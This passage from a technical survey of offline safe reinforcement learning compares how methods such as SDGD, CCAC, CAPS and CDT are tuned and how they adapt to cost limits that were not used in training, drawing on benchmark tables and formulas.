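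PID control makes the multiplier respond faster but requires choosing three gains. Testing every combination of three values per gain takes 27 training runs per task. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* says that both classical and PID multipliers need retuning for each environment, and that large multipliers can destabilise learning by causing overly large gradient steps. The method in the 2024 finetuning paper adjusts the PID gains automatically from recent costs, but its adjustment rule has three coefficients of its own.

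### Guidance weights in a diffusion planner

SDGD has one weight for conditioning on the cost limit and another for reward guidance. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests 16 combinations of these weights on MetaDrive. Each cell shows reward followed by normalised cost.

| Reward guidance | Conditioning weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 | Weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
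| 0.01 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.40 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.41 / 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.30 | 0.43 / 0.16 |
| 0.04 | 0.49 / 0.78 | 0.44 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.18 |
| 0.08 | 0.51 / 1.84 | 0.46 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.21 |

Fifteen of the 16 combinations are safe, which supports the paper's claim of robustness. But the unsafe one is right next to the safe one with the highest reward, so anyone who tunes for reward will move towards the unsafe setting. At a conditioning weight of 1, doubling the guidance from 0.04 to 0.08 increases the reward by only 0.02 and raises the cost from 0.78 to 1.84.

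A conditioning weight of 4 is a sensible precaution because it keeps cost at 0.52 or below at every level of guidance, and reward is at most 0.08 lower than at the best safe setting. A weight of 8 is even safer, but strong guidance then reduces reward to 0.31.

These two weights act only while the model generates plans, so one trained model is enough to test the whole grid. SDGD's other main settings affect the training of its reward predictor. One of them, the penalty for plans that start with a violation, follows from the highest and lowest rewards in the dataset, so it needs no trial runs.

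### Loss weights in combined methods

QPT's weights are part of the training loss, so each new value requires another training run. Hu and colleagues varied the reward weight $\eta_1$ and the cost weight $\eta_2$ on SwimmerVelocity and HopperVelocity. On HopperVelocity, reward rose as $\eta_1$ increased to 1, then dropped sharply at 2, probably because the reward critic began to outweigh imitation and pulled the policy towards actions whose values it could not estimate reliably. Within a certain range, raising $\eta_2$ lowered both cost and reward.

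Increasing the weight on reward does not always increase reward. This makes tuning harder than choosing a point on a smooth trade-off, because a user who raises the weight in response to disappointing reward may make things worse.

In DRCORL, the pull towards the data must have the right strength. The loss multiplies the distance from recorded behaviour by $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is a temperature. Guo and colleagues compared three schedules for $\beta$: a constant 0.02, $0.01\sqrt{t}$ and $0.01t + 0.04$, where $t$ is the number of passes through training. The square-root schedule earned the highest reward and was very stable. However, at $t = 100$ the three schedules weight the distance by 50, 10 and about 1. Because they differ greatly in strength as well as shape, the comparison cannot show that a square-root shape is best.

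EpiFlow, which tries to avoid all violations, has no cost limit to tune. It does have an expectile setting $\tau$, which controls how far the value estimate leans towards the best recorded outcomes. In the boat navigation task, Tayal and colleagues found the following:

| $\tau$ | Average total reward | Safety rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −485.9 | 88.9% | 1.95 |
| 0.7 | −492.4 | 98.9% | 0.09 |
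| 0.8 | −496.0 | 99.9% | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | −496.1 | 100% | 0.00 |

Safety improved steadily while reward fell by about 2%. Tayal and colleagues warn against setting $\tau$ close to 1, because the estimate then depends on rare outcomes that may have been lucky. EpiFlow was much less sensitive to the weight that keeps its policy near the data. On HalfCheetahVelocity, a thousandfold increase in that weight left reward between 0.92 and 0.94 and raised normalised cost only from 0.00 to 0.05.

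Some methods do well without separate settings for each task. CDT did so in its original experiment, and Guo and colleagues say that DRCORL does too, although their main table covers only four tasks, all velocity tasks. But a transformer can't use the same reward target for every task, because total rewards differ so much between tasks. Hu and colleagues write that setting the reward and cost targets by hand takes extensive trial and error, and QPT uses 50 candidate targets partly to avoid this.

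### Choosing settings without a simulator

In all of the sweeps above, the researchers identified safe settings by running the policies in a simulator, which a truly offline user cannot do.

Researchers can also use test results to choose which scores to report, as happened with QPT. Hu and colleagues' table of settings lists one value for each network setting across all tasks but omits $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, so readers cannot tell whether those weights varied between tasks. An operator could train the same configurations and still not know which one to deploy on the road.

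Offline reinforcement learning has this problem even without cost limits. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov on unreported online evaluations. They measured how each algorithm's performance changes with the number of evaluations available for tuning, and concluded that behaviour cloning outperformed all the other baselines. BC-Safe is similarly appealing in part because it adds almost nothing to tune.

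The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from data that other policies collected. One method, importance sampling, reweights each recorded trajectory by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it:

$$\hat J_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, C(\tau_i), \qquad w_i = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

If the new policy is 10% more likely than the recorded drivers to take each action in a 200-step trajectory, that trajectory's importance-sampling weight is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. A few such trajectories then dominate the estimate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that the variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with trajectory length. The main alternatives are fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which trains a critic for the finished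 policy, and running the policy in a learned model of the environment. Both have their own settings to tune first. The paper proposes ways to select among candidate critics and models using data alone. One of these, LSTD-Tournament, gave promising results on a small control environment.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same objection to FQE and offers TOReL, a method for tuning other offline learners without interacting with the environment. Of the four learners tested, TOReL performed particularly well with ReBRAC. An online tuning algorithm needed substantial interaction to identify good ReBRAC settings reliably.

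A simpler approach is to compare policies using the learner's own critic. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) does this for a policy that decides how long buses should wait at stops to keep them evenly spaced. It trains policies with different settings, scores each by its average critic value at the end of training, and then tests each one in 100 simulated episodes to check whether the scores were useful. Four of the policies kept the buses more evenly spaced than a policy trained online. Scoring policies this way takes little computation, but if the critic overestimates a bad policy, the score will also favor that policy.

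These methods are better suited to maximising reward than to meeting a cost limit, which requires an accurate cost estimate. Suppose a user trains 20 configurations, all with a true cost of 13, and the cost estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. There is about a 75% chance that at least one configuration appears to be within a limit of 10. If the user then picks the most rewarding policy that looks safe, it will be one that exceeds the limit but had its cost underestimated.

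A cautious estimate reduces this risk. During training, DRCORL uses Guo and colleagues' upper estimate from several critics, which could also help choose between finished policies. Guo and colleagues convert the critics' discounted values into a cost per episode by averaging over recorded states and multiplying by $(1-\gamma)L$, where $L$ is the episode length. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 200 steps, an average value of 5 becomes a cost of 10, which can be compared directly with the limit. The conversion assumes that the new policy will meet states similar to the recorded ones, which may not be true under distribution shift.

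Some failures can be detected without running the policy. EpiFlow's value function should change with the reward target, and Tayal and colleagues advise checking this when setting the weight of the penalty described earlier. If the value function doesn't change, the network is badly trained, although a normal response does not prove that the policy is safe. Tayal and colleagues also recommend tuning on a validation set and checking the resulting balance of reward and safety, which again requires a way to measure the policy's true cost.

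Generative methods have an advantage when a few supervised trials are possible. An operator can change a transformer's targets or SDGD's guidance weights between test drives, starting with cautious values, as Wachi and colleagues do with PLS. Changing a step size or a loss weight requires another training run. Guo and colleagues also describe a hybrid version of DRCORL that checks its cost in a simulator or on a limited number of real trajectories, but this version is no longer purely offline.

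### Training one model or many

A multiplier method needs a new policy for each limit, so evaluating one on all 38 DSRL tasks with three limits and three repeats takes 342 training runs. A model that accepts the limit as an input needs 114. Testing ten configurations of each would multiply both numbers by ten, so tuning can easily take more training runs than retraining for new limits.

The single model is not always larger. QPT's transformer has three layers of width 128, or about 590,000 weights in a standard design. In Tayal and colleagues' comparison, BCQ-Lag used a variational autoencoder whose encoder and decoder each had two hidden layers of 750 units. The connections between those hidden layers alone contain more than 1.1 million weights. The transformer does more computation per weight, because it applies its weights to 40 tokens (four for each of ten steps). QPT also trains four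 critics alongside the transformer, for 100,000 steps on most tasks and 200,000 on MetaDrive.

Methods that act quickly often need extra stages of training. DRCORL trains a diffusion model and critics before it extracts its simple policy. EpiFlow trains six value networks, a flow model and a final policy. Even so, EpiFlow's training time was towards the lower end of the methods Tayal and colleagues timed.

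### Decisions per second

Diffusion planners are slow. The SDGD paper reports that, on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, SDGD made 2.1 decisions per second and TREBI made 1.1. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 7 metres between SDGD's decisions and nearly 14 between TREBI's. A planner can carry out several steps of each plan before making another, but it cannot respond to a pedestrian who steps into the road in the meantime.

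Diffusion policies take time to act because they denoise in repeated steps, even when they generate only a single action. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) puts the usual number at 5 to 100 network evaluations per action, compared with one for a conventional policy. If each evaluation took a millisecond, the policy could act 10 to 200 times a second, which is fast enough for some robots but not others.

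A transformer avoids this by producing each action in one pass. A graphics processor can handle QPT's 50 candidates as a single batch, which limits the delay they add.

One way to avoid diffusion's slow sampling is to use a flow model, which needs fewer steps, and train a one-step policy from it. EpiFlow's flow model takes five steps, but its final policy needs only one pass. Tayal and colleagues also replaced FISOR's diffusion policy with a one-step flow policy while keeping FISOR's safety value. On all nine tasks, the new version had at least as much reward as the original and no more cost, so a faster policy need not perform worse. Part of the improvement may come from the different training objective.

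The second is to use diffusion only in training, as DRCORL does. When Guo and colleagues timed 1,000 actions on HalfCheetahVelocity, BCQ-Lag and CPQ were the fastest, and DRCORL was faster than the transformer and diffusion methods. Unlike DRCORL's bell curve, EpiFlow's policy can still represent two equally good ways around an obstacle, because it takes random noise as an input. Neither policy takes a cost limit as an input, so, unlike the planner, both must be retrained when the limit changes.

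## Cost limits not used in training

Several methods are meant to follow a new cost limit without retraining, which papers often call zero-shot adaptation. This is useful when there are too many limits to train a policy for each, as on an advertising platform where every client sets its own budget. An operator who needs only a limit of 10 in the rain and 20 on a dry road can train two policies instead. The tests of zero-shot adaptation differ greatly in difficulty.

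### Four kinds of new limit

Suppose the recorded runs of the example car have total costs from 0 to 40. A new limit can then be new in four ways:

1. It lies inside the recorded range, such as 15. The data contain runs that cost about 15, even if nobody chose that number during training.
2. It lies in a band of costs that researchers have removed from the data. For example, they delete every run that cost less than 10 and then set a limit of 5.
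3. It lies beyond the recorded range, such as 60.
4. It changes during an episode, for instance because it starts to rain.

*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes cost limits inside the data's range from limits beyond it, and reports that its transformer adapts to both. The transformer generates candidate actions that suit the remaining cost, discards those it predicts to be unsafe, and takes the one with the highest expected return, much as QPT does.

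A limit above every recorded cost, such as 60, is easy to stay within because all the recorded behaviour satisfies it. The only danger is that the network behaves erratically when given an unfamiliar number. A limit below every remaining run's cost is much harder, because no complete run shows how to stay within it.

### Why a multiplier works for only one limit

An ordinary multiplier method uses the limit only in the dual update. The policy takes the state of the car as input, but not the limit or the multiplier. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.2 per step outside the lane led to 14 such steps per episode, and a penalty of 0.5 led to 3. If training with a limit of 10 settles on a multiplier of 0.325, the finished policy drives as if each step outside the lane carries that penalty. An operator who later wants a limit of 3 needs a new policy trained at 0.5, because the old one has no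 input that changes the limit.

Liu and colleagues warn that varying the limit during training can make the multiplier unstable. Suppose the policy's cost is 12 and the limit alternates between 5 and 20. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier alternately rises by 0.35 and falls by 0.40, without settling at the right value for either limit. Requiring one policy to satisfy every limit also fails because, as Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the strictest limit dominates the others.

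The policy cannot adjust to a new cost limit because it does not receive the limit as an input, but a multiplier method can be changed to provide it. BCORLE($\lambda$), the multiplier method in the advertising test, already handled different budgets. For agents that still collect data during training, *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates value functions for unseen limits and trains the policy with the limit as an input.

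### Sweeps with transformers and diffusion models

In 2023, Liu and colleagues ran the first sweep of this kind for CDT. They held the reward target fixed, varied the cost target and compared CDT with multi-task behaviour cloning. This baseline is an ordinary imitation network, $\pi(a \mid s, \kappa)$, that takes the current state $s$ and a total episode cost $\kappa$ as inputs. The value of $\kappa$ is the recorded episode's total cost during training and the cost limit at deployment.

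For cost limits within the recorded range, the cloning network adapted to some extent, while CDT's cost followed the limit closely and stayed below it. For limits above the highest recorded cost, the cloning network's cost rose sharply on CarRun, and its reward fell sharply on the other tasks. CDT's reward and cost levelled off. This is sensible when the data contain no higher-cost behaviour to imitate, but any recorded behaviour would satisfy these limits.

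The comparison does not show that the transformer caused the difference in results, because CDT also had a reward target, a cost-to-go that counts down during the episode, and relabelled training trajectories, all of which the cloning network lacked.

The wider sweep in *GAS*, mentioned earlier, tested limits from 10% to 90% of each task's maximum cost. Most of CDT's violations occurred at the strictest limits. GAS stayed below the limit throughout, and its reward kept rising at looser limits, where CDT was too conservative.

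SDGD, the diffusion planner, was tested more narrowly. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies limits of 10, 20 and 30 to four tasks with a single trained model. SDGD stayed within each limit and earned more reward as the limit rose. Most of the other methods either exceeded the tighter limits or were too cautious at the looser ones. With so few tasks and such a narrow range of limits, this is modest evidence for a general claim, although SDGD's results at a limit of 10 cover the whole benchmark.

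### A multiplier for every limit

Critic-based methods can adapt as well. CCAC, the constraint-conditioned actor-critic of Guo and colleagues, gives the limit to its critics, its policy and its multiplier:

1. Label each recorded step with the cost still to come in that run, and treat this as the budget the driver had left. The label is the same as CDT's cost-to-go.
2. Train a variational autoencoder to generate states and actions typical of a given budget.
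3. Train a classifier to recognise steps that are too costly for a budget. A step with 12 units still to come counts as acceptable for a budget of 20 and unacceptable for a budget of 10.
4. Freeze both models. Train the cost critic to fit the recorded costs, while raising its estimates for generated steps that the classifier rejects.
5. Train the policy and its multiplier for all the budgets in the data at once.

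The last step solves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a \mid \kappa)\big] - \sum_{\kappa}\lambda(\kappa)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,a \mid \kappa)\big]-\kappa\Big),$$

where $\lambda(\kappa)$ is the output of a neural network. In the example, that network could learn a price of 0.5 for a limit of 3 and 0.2 for a limit of 14. At deployment, the car starts with whatever budget the operator chooses and subtracts each cost as it occurs.

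The fourth step resembles CPQ's treatment of unfamiliar actions, and the raised estimates also spread to some acceptable steps. Guo and colleagues found that this made the policy only slightly more cautious. Removing the autoencoder and classifier raised cost substantially and lowered reward somewhat.

In the CCAC paper's own sweep over cost limits, CCAC's cost rose with the limit and stayed below it even when the limit was small. CDT sometimes earned more reward but exceeded the limit. Results reported elsewhere are much less favourable to CCAC. The table counts the Bullet tasks on which each method's reward changed between tight limits (10–30% of the maximum cost) and loose ones (70–90%), based on the scores in *GAS*.

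| Method | Tasks where reward rose | Tasks where reward stayed the same | Tasks where reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| CDT | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| CAPS | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| CCAC | 4 | 0 | 4 |

CCAC's average reward rose only from 0.55 to 0.61. On DroneCircle, its reward fell from 0.35 to 0.21 although its cost limit was much higher. On AntRun, it incurred almost no cost at either setting and earned very little reward. On BallRun, its cost averaged 3.65 times the tight limits, whereas Guo and colleagues measured 0.27 times a limit of 5 on the same task. Such a large difference probably comes from the training or the settings, and it suggests that CCAC is hard to reproduce.

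### Converting discounted costs

Using a critic that estimates discounted cost also requires converting each limit on total cost into a limit on discounted cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 200 steps, ten lane departures in the first ten steps have a discounted cost of 9.6, and ten in the last ten steps have a discounted cost of 1.4. Both runs have a total cost of 10, so no single conversion factor is right for both.

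*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) handles cost limits not used in training by extending implicit Q-learning, an offline method that estimates values from recorded actions only. Implicit Q-learning weights its reward estimate towards the better recorded actions, which implies a policy that chooses those actions more often. C2IQL estimates cost for that same policy, so its reward and cost estimates are consistent. A separate model then reconstructs the undiscounted total cost from the discounted values. The method also takes the cost limit as an input, so one model can serve several limits.

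Liu, Li and Zhang report that C2IQL earned higher rewards than the baselines on DSRL at several cost limits, while keeping cost within each one. All three also worked on GAS, but the GAS comparison leaves out C2IQL, so it does not show which method adapts better.

### Switching between policies

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to adapt without using the limit in training at all. (The same group later developed O3SRL.) Their method, CAPS, trains several policies and chooses between them at every step:

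1. Train a reward critic that ignores cost, and a cost critic that ignores reward.
2. Derive a fast policy from the reward critic and a cautious one from the cost critic. If more policies are wanted, derive them from $Q_r - \lambda_k Q_c$ with different fixed values of $\lambda_k$.
3. While driving, let each policy propose an action. Keep the proposals whose predicted future cost, added to the cost so far, is within the limit.
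4. Take the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If none remains, take the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the car has used 4 units. The fast policy proposes full throttle, with a predicted cost of 5, and the cautious policy proposes braking, with a predicted cost of 1. Since $4 + 5$ is below 10, the car accelerates. Once it has used 7 units, full throttle would bring the total to 12, so the car brakes. If the operator raises the limit to 15, the car can accelerate again immediately.

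Chemingui and colleagues found that two policies were enough, although four did somewhat better and eight added little more. They therefore used one fast and one cautious policy, which leaves no $\lambda_k$ to choose.

However, the cost critic's estimate is for a car that drives as cautiously as possible after the current action, while the reward critic's is for one that keeps driving fast. The car may therefore choose an action for a reward that the limit will later prevent it from collecting. It may also use up most of its cost budget early and drive very slowly for the rest of the episode. Chemingui and colleagues describe choosing by predicted reward as heuristic.

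Their safety theorem covers any policy that follows this rule with an exact cost critic. From step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, the expected remaining cost is at most

$$\max\big\{V_c^*(s),\;\kappa - c_{<t}\big\} + (T-t)\,\epsilon .$$

Here $V_c^*(s)$ is the lowest achievable future cost, $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, and $\epsilon$ measures the environment's randomness as the largest difference in lowest achievable cost between two states that the same action could lead to. In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy stays within the limit whenever that is possible. At the blind junction described earlier, $\epsilon$ is 20, so over 200 steps the bound allows 4,000 units of cost above the limit, although the car cannot incur more than 200 in total.

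Chemingui and colleagues also tried replacing the critics with ones trained by fitted Q evaluation to predict each policy's own reward and cost. The new cost critic often predicted that every proposed action would exceed the cost limit, so the car kept falling back on the action with the lowest predicted cost and earned little reward. Replacing only the reward critic made almost no difference. This is further evidence that accuracy matters more for cost estimates than for reward estimates.

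The next table shows on how many of the 38 DSRL tasks each method stayed within the cost limit at six settings. Each setting is a pair of limits, the first for BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive and the second for SafetyGymnasium. One version of CAPS uses IQL (implicit Q-learning) as its offline learner, and the other uses SAC+BC, which adds an imitation term to a standard learner.

| Limits | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
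|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 15 and 30 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 and 60 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

CAPS did better than CDT at every setting. Its reward rose on all eight Bullet tasks in the GAS comparison, which suggests that it adapts to the limit. The rising counts alone don't show this, because a policy that ignores the limit also passes more tests as the limit loosens.

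At the strictest setting, both versions of CAPS failed on more than half the tasks. One cause may be that the policies share most of their network layers, which improved overall results but raised the cost of the cautious policy. On CarGoal1, that cost rose from about 10 to 15 in the IQL version and from almost zero to about 20 in the other. The cautious policy is the fallback, and with a cost of 15 it cannot keep the car within a limit of 10. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a cost of about 15 for CAPS on this task at a limit of 10, which fits that explanation.

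### When every cheap run is missing

Apart from the upper end of CDT's sweep, these sweeps use limits that the data cover. Guo and colleagues ran a harder test on nine tasks. They deleted every run with a cost below 10 (below 20 on the velocity tasks), retrained each method and set the limit at half that threshold. Every remaining run therefore had a cost of at least twice the limit. In the table, a reward of 1 equals that of the best recorded run within the limit.

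| Method | All data, reward / cost | Tasks kept, of 9 | Cheap runs deleted, reward / cost | Tasks kept, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 0.91 / 0.39 | 9 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 9 |
| FISOR | 0.51 / 0.27 | 8 | 0.44 / 0.22 | 9 |
| CQL-Sauté | 0.55 / 2.29 | 4 | 0.45 / 4.91 | 3 |
| CDT | 0.90 / 1.84 | 3 | 0.91 / 2.41 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.89 / 16.72 | 1 | 1.09 / 20.44 | 0 |

CCAC lost little reward and stayed within the cost limit on every task. Guo and colleagues attribute this to stitching, since a run whose total cost is too high can still contain long safe stretches. FISOR's result supports this explanation. FISOR learns from the cost of individual steps and never uses a run's total cost, so deleting the low-cost runs hardly affected it.

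The test is also slightly easier than it sounds, because the budget labels count down as costs occur. A run with a total cost of 12 still contains steps labelled 5, 4 and so on down to 0, so a budget of 5 is new only early in an episode. In tasks where a robot runs in circles, early states look much like late ones, and a policy that sees only the current state can use what it learned from the later steps. CDT had the same labels but failed on all nine tasks, as one would expect from a method that imitates whole runs.

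Guo and colleagues also varied the limit from 3 to 9, and from 3 to 18 on the velocity tasks. CCAC adapted across both ranges, while CDT and CQL-Sauté either exceeded the limits or earned little reward. However, Guo and colleagues were testing their own method, and CCAC has done far worse in tests by others. They also didn't test limits that fall in a gap in the middle of the data's cost range, where the data contain runs that cost 5 and runs that cost 30 but none in between. A cautious policy could stay within such a limit by imitating the low-cost runs, so a test should check whether the policy uses the extra cost the limit allows.

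### Whether the generative model matters

A policy can adapt to new cost limits without a generative model. Plain behavior cloning with the limit as an input adapted to some extent within the recorded range. GAS replaced CDT's transformer with an ordinary feed-forward network and followed the limit more closely. CCAC uses a generative model in training, but its policy is a small network with two hidden layers. CAPS can work without any generative model.

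Using a generative model is not enough to handle cost limits that were not used in training. FISOR is a diffusion method, but it behaves the same way at every limit. When the SDGD paper removed the limit from SDGD's inputs and kept the rest of the planner, the planner exceeded the limit.

A method therefore has to use the cost limit somewhere, but supplying it as an input is not enough. The clearest example is CQL-Sauté, which Guo and colleagues built by adding the remaining budget to the state of CQL, an offline learner that deliberately underestimates the reward of unfamiliar actions. CQL-Sauté received its budget at every step and still broke the limit on five of the nine tasks when trained on all the data. CCAC receives the same information, but it also learns which actions are too costly for each budget. GAS learns what reward is achievable within each cost target, and CAPS checks every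 action against the limit directly. The success of these three methods probably depends on linking the limit to the choice of action.

A cleaner experiment would train a transformer and a plain network on the same labels with the same loss, then test both across a range of cost limits. The closest to this is the CarCircle test in *GAS* described earlier, in which cutting CDT's memory to a single step made almost no difference.

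### Limits that change during an episode

Changing the budget during an episode is the least tested of the four cases. Guo and colleagues doubled the budget halfway through each episode, from 5 to 10 on the Run and Circle tasks and from 10 to 20 on the velocity tasks. The budget only falls in the training data, so an increase was new to every method. CCAC adjusted without exceeding the limit or losing reward, while each of the other methods either exceeded the limit or lost reward.

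*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* raises the cost limit from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode and compares SDGD with TREBI and CCAC. SDGD kept its cost below the limit at each stage and earned more reward as the limit rose. A planner suits this kind of change because it can apply the new limit in its next plan, about half a second later at SDGD's speed.

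Both tests only raise the limit, so an agent that fails to adjust stays safe and just loses some reward. Failing to adjust to a lower limit is more serious because it may cause an accident. If it starts to rain when the car has used 3 of its 10 units and the operator lowers the limit to 5, the remaining budget drops from 7 to 2 in a single step. CCAC and CAPS should in principle handle this, because they choose each action from the current state and the remaining budget, and the data contain many steps with 2 units left. CDT also takes its last ten steps as input, and these would include a drop unlike any in its training data. But the car may already be entering a bend at a speed that will use 4 units whatever it does next, in which case no method can keep it within the new limit.
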